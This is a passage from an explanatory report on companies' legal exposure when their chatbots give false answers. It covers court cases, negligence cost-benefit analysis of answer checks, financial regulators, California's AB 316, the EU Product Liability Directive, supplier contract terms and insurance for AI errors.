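| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Defamation | Yes | Helped the provider in two ways | None | Trial court ruling of May 2025 |

Air Canada and Aesthetify, the two companies whose chatbots misdescribed their own business, both lost. The two companies that won ran general-purpose chatbots and had warned their users, and neither claimant could show a loss. PYMNTS headlined its overview of this area "Courts to Companies: You Own What Your Chatbot Says", which fits the first three cases but not the last two.

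A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is therefore weak protection for a company explaining its own policy. The Hamm court found no evidence that consumers distrust chatbots. It thought that many trust computers more than people, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot that its patients did not trust. A specific warning next to an answer, such as "This chatbot cannot approve refunds", might work better, but none of the five cases tested one. It would not help if the chatbot then promised a refund anyway.

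### Does running a check reduce liability?

A check can reduce liability where the claimant has to prove fault, because it is evidence of reasonable care. The Hangzhou court counted RAG and other safeguards in the provider's favour. In *Moffatt*, Rivers found Air Canada careless, but the decision mentions no testing or checking by the airline. It therefore does not settle whether evidence that Air Canada had tested the chatbot on common refund questions and compared each answer with its policy would have changed the outcome.

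US courts sometimes assess negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A failure to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only some of the harm, its cost should be compared with the harm it prevents.

The invented figures from the earlier cost example illustrate this. They assume that 5% of drafts are wrong, that half of the customers who receive a wrong draft rely on it, and that each customer who does loses $800. Without a check, the expected harm to customers is 0.05 × 0.5 × $800, or $20 per answer.

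| Check | Harm prevented per answer | Cost of handovers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with extended thinking | $18.24 | $2.37 |
| Strict logic checker | $19.64 | $4.29 |

Leaving out the LLM judge would look careless, because it prevents $18.24 of harm for $2.37 plus the cost of running it. Choosing the judge over the strict checker would be easier to defend, because the strict checker prevents another $1.40 of harm but adds $1.92 in handovers. Courts rarely calculate negligence this precisely, but the example shows why reasonable care does not always require the strictest check available.

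A check is weaker evidence of care if it could not have caught the error. A court could still find a clinic careless if it checked its chatbot's answers against a page it had failed to update. The Hamm court's discussion of foreseeability suggests that organizations should test obvious questions before launch, such as whether a doctor is a specialist or a ticket is refundable. Dated test results that record the policy version used and the corrections made would be better evidence than a vendor's general accuracy figure.

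Records can also hurt the company. If the log shows that the checker flagged an answer and the system sent it anyway, the customer's lawyer can argue that the company knew about the problem. Deleting logs would destroy the company's evidence of careful checking and might break a duty to preserve documents. The company should instead act on flags and record why whenever a reviewer overrides one.

Checking a chatbot's answers is little defence against an injunction where the law does not require fault. Aesthetify's answers were misleading regardless of the precautions it had taken, and the court found that its later fix did not remove the risk of repetition. The company could probably have avoided the lawsuit by signing the association's undertaking and paying €260, but it would then have owed a penalty for any later breach.

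Companies still have good reason to repair a faulty chatbot, even though the Hamm court used the clinic's repairs as evidence that it controlled the system and that a precaution was feasible. Leaving the chatbot unchanged would have misled more patients and made the clinic look worse. US federal courts reduce the legal risk of repairs by not allowing a later repair to be used to prove negligence. However, it can still be used to prove control or feasibility, the same two points as in Hamm, if the company disputes them.

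An output filter becomes more valuable once an injunction is in place. The Hamm order allows fines only for culpable breaches, so a clinic that tests its filter and responds quickly to failures has a better defence if a forbidden title appears again. The filter also has to catch other wordings, such as "board-certified surgeons", because they would mislead patients in much the same way and the association could go back to court.

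## Regulation, contracts and insurance

A false answer can cost a deployer money even if no customer sues. A regulator can investigate the deployer, the contract for the chatbot may leave the deployer with most of the loss, and its insurer may refuse to pay.

### Financial regulators

FINRA, an industry body, regulates US brokerage firms and can fine them. Its rules prohibit misleading communications with the public, and it can enforce these rules without showing that a customer lost money. Under its May 2024 guidance, a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

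In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) covered generative AI in a separate section for the first time. It lists hallucinations among the risks and warns that incorrect interpretations of "rules, regulations or policies" can affect decisions. The report suggests that firms:

- test a model's accuracy and reliability
- keep logs of prompts and outputs, and record which model version they used and when
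- have people review outputs and check regularly for errors
- find out how their vendors use generative AI.

These suggestions create no new requirements, but an existing rule requires every firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, and a firm that tested nothing and kept no logs would struggle to show that it had one. FINRA found that firms were mainly using generative AI for internal work, especially summarising documents. If the AI misreads a policy, an employee may therefore receive the wrong version first and then repeat it to a client.

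The next edition of FINRA's oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors, and suggests keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. An agent kept out of those systems could still invent a fee waiver and promise the money, but it could not pay it out.

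The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces US consumer finance law. Global Relay's *CFPB issues new spotlight on AI chatbots in banking* reports that the bureau's former director, Rohit Chopra, warned that a poorly deployed bank chatbot could lead to "violations of the law". In May 2025, however, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre. CFPB (2025) announced that the bureau would avoid issuing new guidance, with limited exceptions. The bureau has also dismissed most of its enforcement actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026.

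In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said it would stop publishing consumers' descriptions of their complaints because they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). This will make it harder for outsiders to notice when a bank's chatbot keeps giving the same false answer.

Banks still face legal risk from false chatbot statements, even though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn much of its guidance. The Regulatory Review's *What Does the CFPB’s Mass Guidance Withdrawal Mean?* (2025) argues that the withdrawal has almost no legal significance, because courts now look for the best reading of a statute regardless of the agency's position. The federal ban on deceptive practices in consumer finance is still in force, and state attorneys general can enforce it. The CFPB generally has three years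 to sue after discovering a violation, so a future director could pursue false statements that chatbots make today.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is more active. Its rules require communications to be clear, fair and not misleading, and its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 it launched the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. The Consumer Duty will stay unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, although the law firm expects clarification for autonomous AI. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes the review as holding firms accountable even where they don't directly control parts of a model's behaviour. A bank therefore can't excuse a false answer by blaming its provider for changing the model.

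In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply the existing rules to AI (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). The examples include a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator has found AI failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expect enforcement to follow.

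### A settlement over an advertised hallucination rate

Regulators can also act on what a company claims about its AI's accuracy. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals received it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000 (the same limit).

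The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. In September 2024 they announced a settlement in which Pieces agreed to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces described the settlement as non-financial, although the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

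Pieces denies wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but the company says the attorney general can end it after one.

The settlement didn't establish how often the software was wrong. By the rule of three, to support a claim that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe hallucinations. At two minutes per output, that would take 10,000 hours. A hospital that repeats a vendor's figure to its patients needs the same evidence, because it is making the claim itself.

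The closest later case concerned legal advice rather than healthcare. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company had to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the service's limitations. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

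### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) bars defences like the one Air Canada tried. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system has been unable to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the company that built the model, the vendor that turned it into a chatbot and the airline that put it on its website.

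The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The customer still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". If a chatbot falsely promised a refund, an airline's arguments would fare as follows:

| The airline's argument | Effect of AB 316 |
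|---|---|
| The chatbot made the promise on its own | Barred |
| The customer had already bought the ticket, so the promise caused no loss | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen this answer | Allowed, but weak for a common question |
| The vendor had switched off the checker | Allowed, as evidence of the vendor's fault |

The limits of the barred defence aren't always clear. A claim that nobody could have predicted what the model did might be evidence about foreseeability, or it might be the barred defence in other words. An airline would have trouble with that claim either way, because customers often ask about refunds and models are known to invent rules. Dated tests would at least show which errors the airline had looked for. To blame the vendor, the airline would need logs showing which part of the system failed.

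Another California law may make it more expensive to withhold answers. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A deployer whose checker sends most questions to a person will need enough staff to handle them.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

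The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the previous directive still covers older ones. Article 4 counts software as a product. According to recital 13, in the directive's explanatory introduction, this includes AI systems and software used over the internet.

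Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the product itself or property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The directive therefore does not cover purely financial loss from a wrong policy statement. Recital 24 confirms that "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability. Financial losses count only if they result from one of the listed kinds of damage, as when an injury leads to lost pay.

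| False answer | Customer's loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "You can claim the reduced fare after you travel" | Part of the fare | No |
| "There is no fee for this transfer" | The fee | No |
| "Your insurer covers this scan" | The bill | No |
| "You can safely take double this dose" | Injury, treatment costs and lost pay | Possibly |

The customers in the first three rows may still have claims under national law, because the directive leaves contract and other liability rules in place.

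The wrong dose is a harder case because recital 13 also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

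A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong dose is also just information. The patient could reply that software is a product and that a chatbot generates its answer by running, whereas a newspaper only carries its text. Recital 32 of the directive supports the patient, since it would keep manufacturers liable for harm from products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. Until a court decides, a deployer whose chatbot gives medical advice should assume the directive might apply.

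The deployer could also count as a manufacturer. Article 4 defines a manufacturer to include anyone who has a product designed or made, or who presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it. A clinic that commissions a chatbot and puts its own name on it may therefore be liable alongside the vendor.

Here, unlike in a negligence case, careful testing doesn't excuse a defective product. Testing can still prevent the defect or help to show that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Under Recital 31, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult to argue for an error as well known as hallucination.

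The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which can include logs. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

### How contracts divide the loss

A deployer that has compensated a customer may want to recover the money from its suppliers. Suppliers' standard terms usually make this difficult by disclaiming accuracy, capping liability and limiting the claims the supplier will pay.

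AWS's service terms make customers and their users responsible for advice given and actions taken on the basis of its AI services, and state that generative AI may produce inaccurate content. Anthropic's commercial terms leave the customer to decide when an answer needs human review, and require the customer to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. An airline that displays this warning meets this obligation to Anthropic, but a general warning did little to protect the companies that lost their cases in British Columbia and Germany.

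**Liability caps.** OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited each side's total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Such terms change often, so a deployer has to read the version it signs.

**Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a claim. OpenAI's indemnity in those terms covered claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but not claims by people who had relied on a false refund rule. The terms also required the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own application. If a passenger sued OpenAI over an airline's chatbot, the airline might have had to pay for OpenAI's defence.

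Many deployers buy from a chatbot vendor, which in turn buys from a model provider. Suppose an airline pays its vendor $60,000 a year and the vendor pays the model provider $12,000 for that airline's traffic. Each contract caps liability at a year's fees. The chatbot gives 400 customers a false refund rule, and the airline pays each of them $650, or $260,000 in total. Even if both suppliers had broken their contracts, the loss would be divided like this:

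| Company | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Airline | $200,000 |
| Chatbot vendor | $48,000 |
| Model provider | $12,000 |

This is close to the best outcome for the airline. If the accuracy disclaimers hold, the suppliers have not broken any promise and the airline bears the full $260,000.

The model provider can reasonably argue that it doesn't know the airline's refund rules and can't check answers against them. A vendor that loaded the documents, built the search and sold the checker has a weaker argument. A deployer with bargaining power should therefore concentrate on promises about the vendor's own work: entering policy changes within a set time, running the checker on every answer, announcing model changes in advance and handing over the logs after an incident. Breaches of these promises are easier to prove than breaches of a vague promise of accuracy. A higher liability cap for such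 breaches would make the promises worth more.

These clauses bind only the companies that sign them, so they don't limit what a misled customer can claim from the airline. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive also forbids using a contract to limit what an injured person can recover under the directive.

### Insurance for AI errors

Most companies have some liability insurance, but it may not cover a false policy statement. General liability insurance usually covers injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, so it doesn't cover a lost refund. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers financial losses from mistakes in a company's services. It typically pays when someone makes a claim during the policy period and the company reports it in time.

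Small claims rarely reach the insurer, because the deductible, the part of a loss that the company pays itself, is often thousands of dollars. Insurance would not have helped Air Canada with an order for C$812. It is more useful when a chatbot gives hundreds of customers the same false rule, or when one wrong answer leads to a serious injury.

Older insurance policies often don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure whether they cover it. In spring 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched insurance specifically for AI errors with Chaucer and other underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It covers legal costs and damages if a customer or another third party sues over an underperforming AI tool.

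Armilla's insurance pays only if the AI performs worse than the insurer expected when it assessed the system, so one wrong answer is not enough. An example reported at the launch was a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If it answers 1,000 refund questions a month, wrong answers rise from 50 to 150. The insurer already expected 50 errors a month, so a company whose chatbot makes only that many could face claims against it without being able to collect on the policy. Whether the insurance covers all 150 errors after the fall or only the extra 100 would depend on the policy's wording.

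Insurance for AI performance requires a measurement that the insurer and the customer both accept. Armilla assesses the model before insuring it. Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, also ties cover to a measurable standard. A company that arranges insurance for AI agents created AIUC-1, a standard for those agents that includes outside testing for hallucinations.

The number of test answers matters as much as the score. On a random sample of 100 answers, a chatbot that is truly 95% accurate could easily score from 91% to 99%, so a modest fall could be chance. With 1,000 answers, the range narrows to about 94% to 96%. The deployer also needs to keep the original test and the later results, or it can't show that performance fell.

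Other insurers have instead moved to exclude generative AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. It could leave a clinic without general liability cover for a wrong dose, or a company without cover for a false accusation like those in the Google and OpenAI cases. It makes little difference to a lost refund, which general liability insurance didn't cover anyway.

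W. R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion is a bigger threat to a company that explains its rules through a chatbot. The insurer wrote it for policies that include professional liability, and it excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it would apply even if an employee had approved the chatbot's answer. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

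Insurers can usually absorb one company's mistake, but these exclusions reflect a reasonable worry that a faulty update to a widely used model could cause thousands of companies to give false answers in the same week. Different models also share some errors, so insuring companies that use different providers reduces this risk less than it seems to. A false rule in one airline's files doesn't pose this danger, so an insurer could cover such mistakes while excluding failures of the underlying model.

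Before relying on an insurance policy, a deployer should check whether it excludes generative AI, whether it covers purely financial losses and voluntary refunds, and whether claims arising from the same false rule count as one claim with one deductible. The deployer should also describe its safeguards accurately when applying for cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A deployer that tells its insurer it checks every answer, but skips the check when traffic is heavy, also risks losing its cover.
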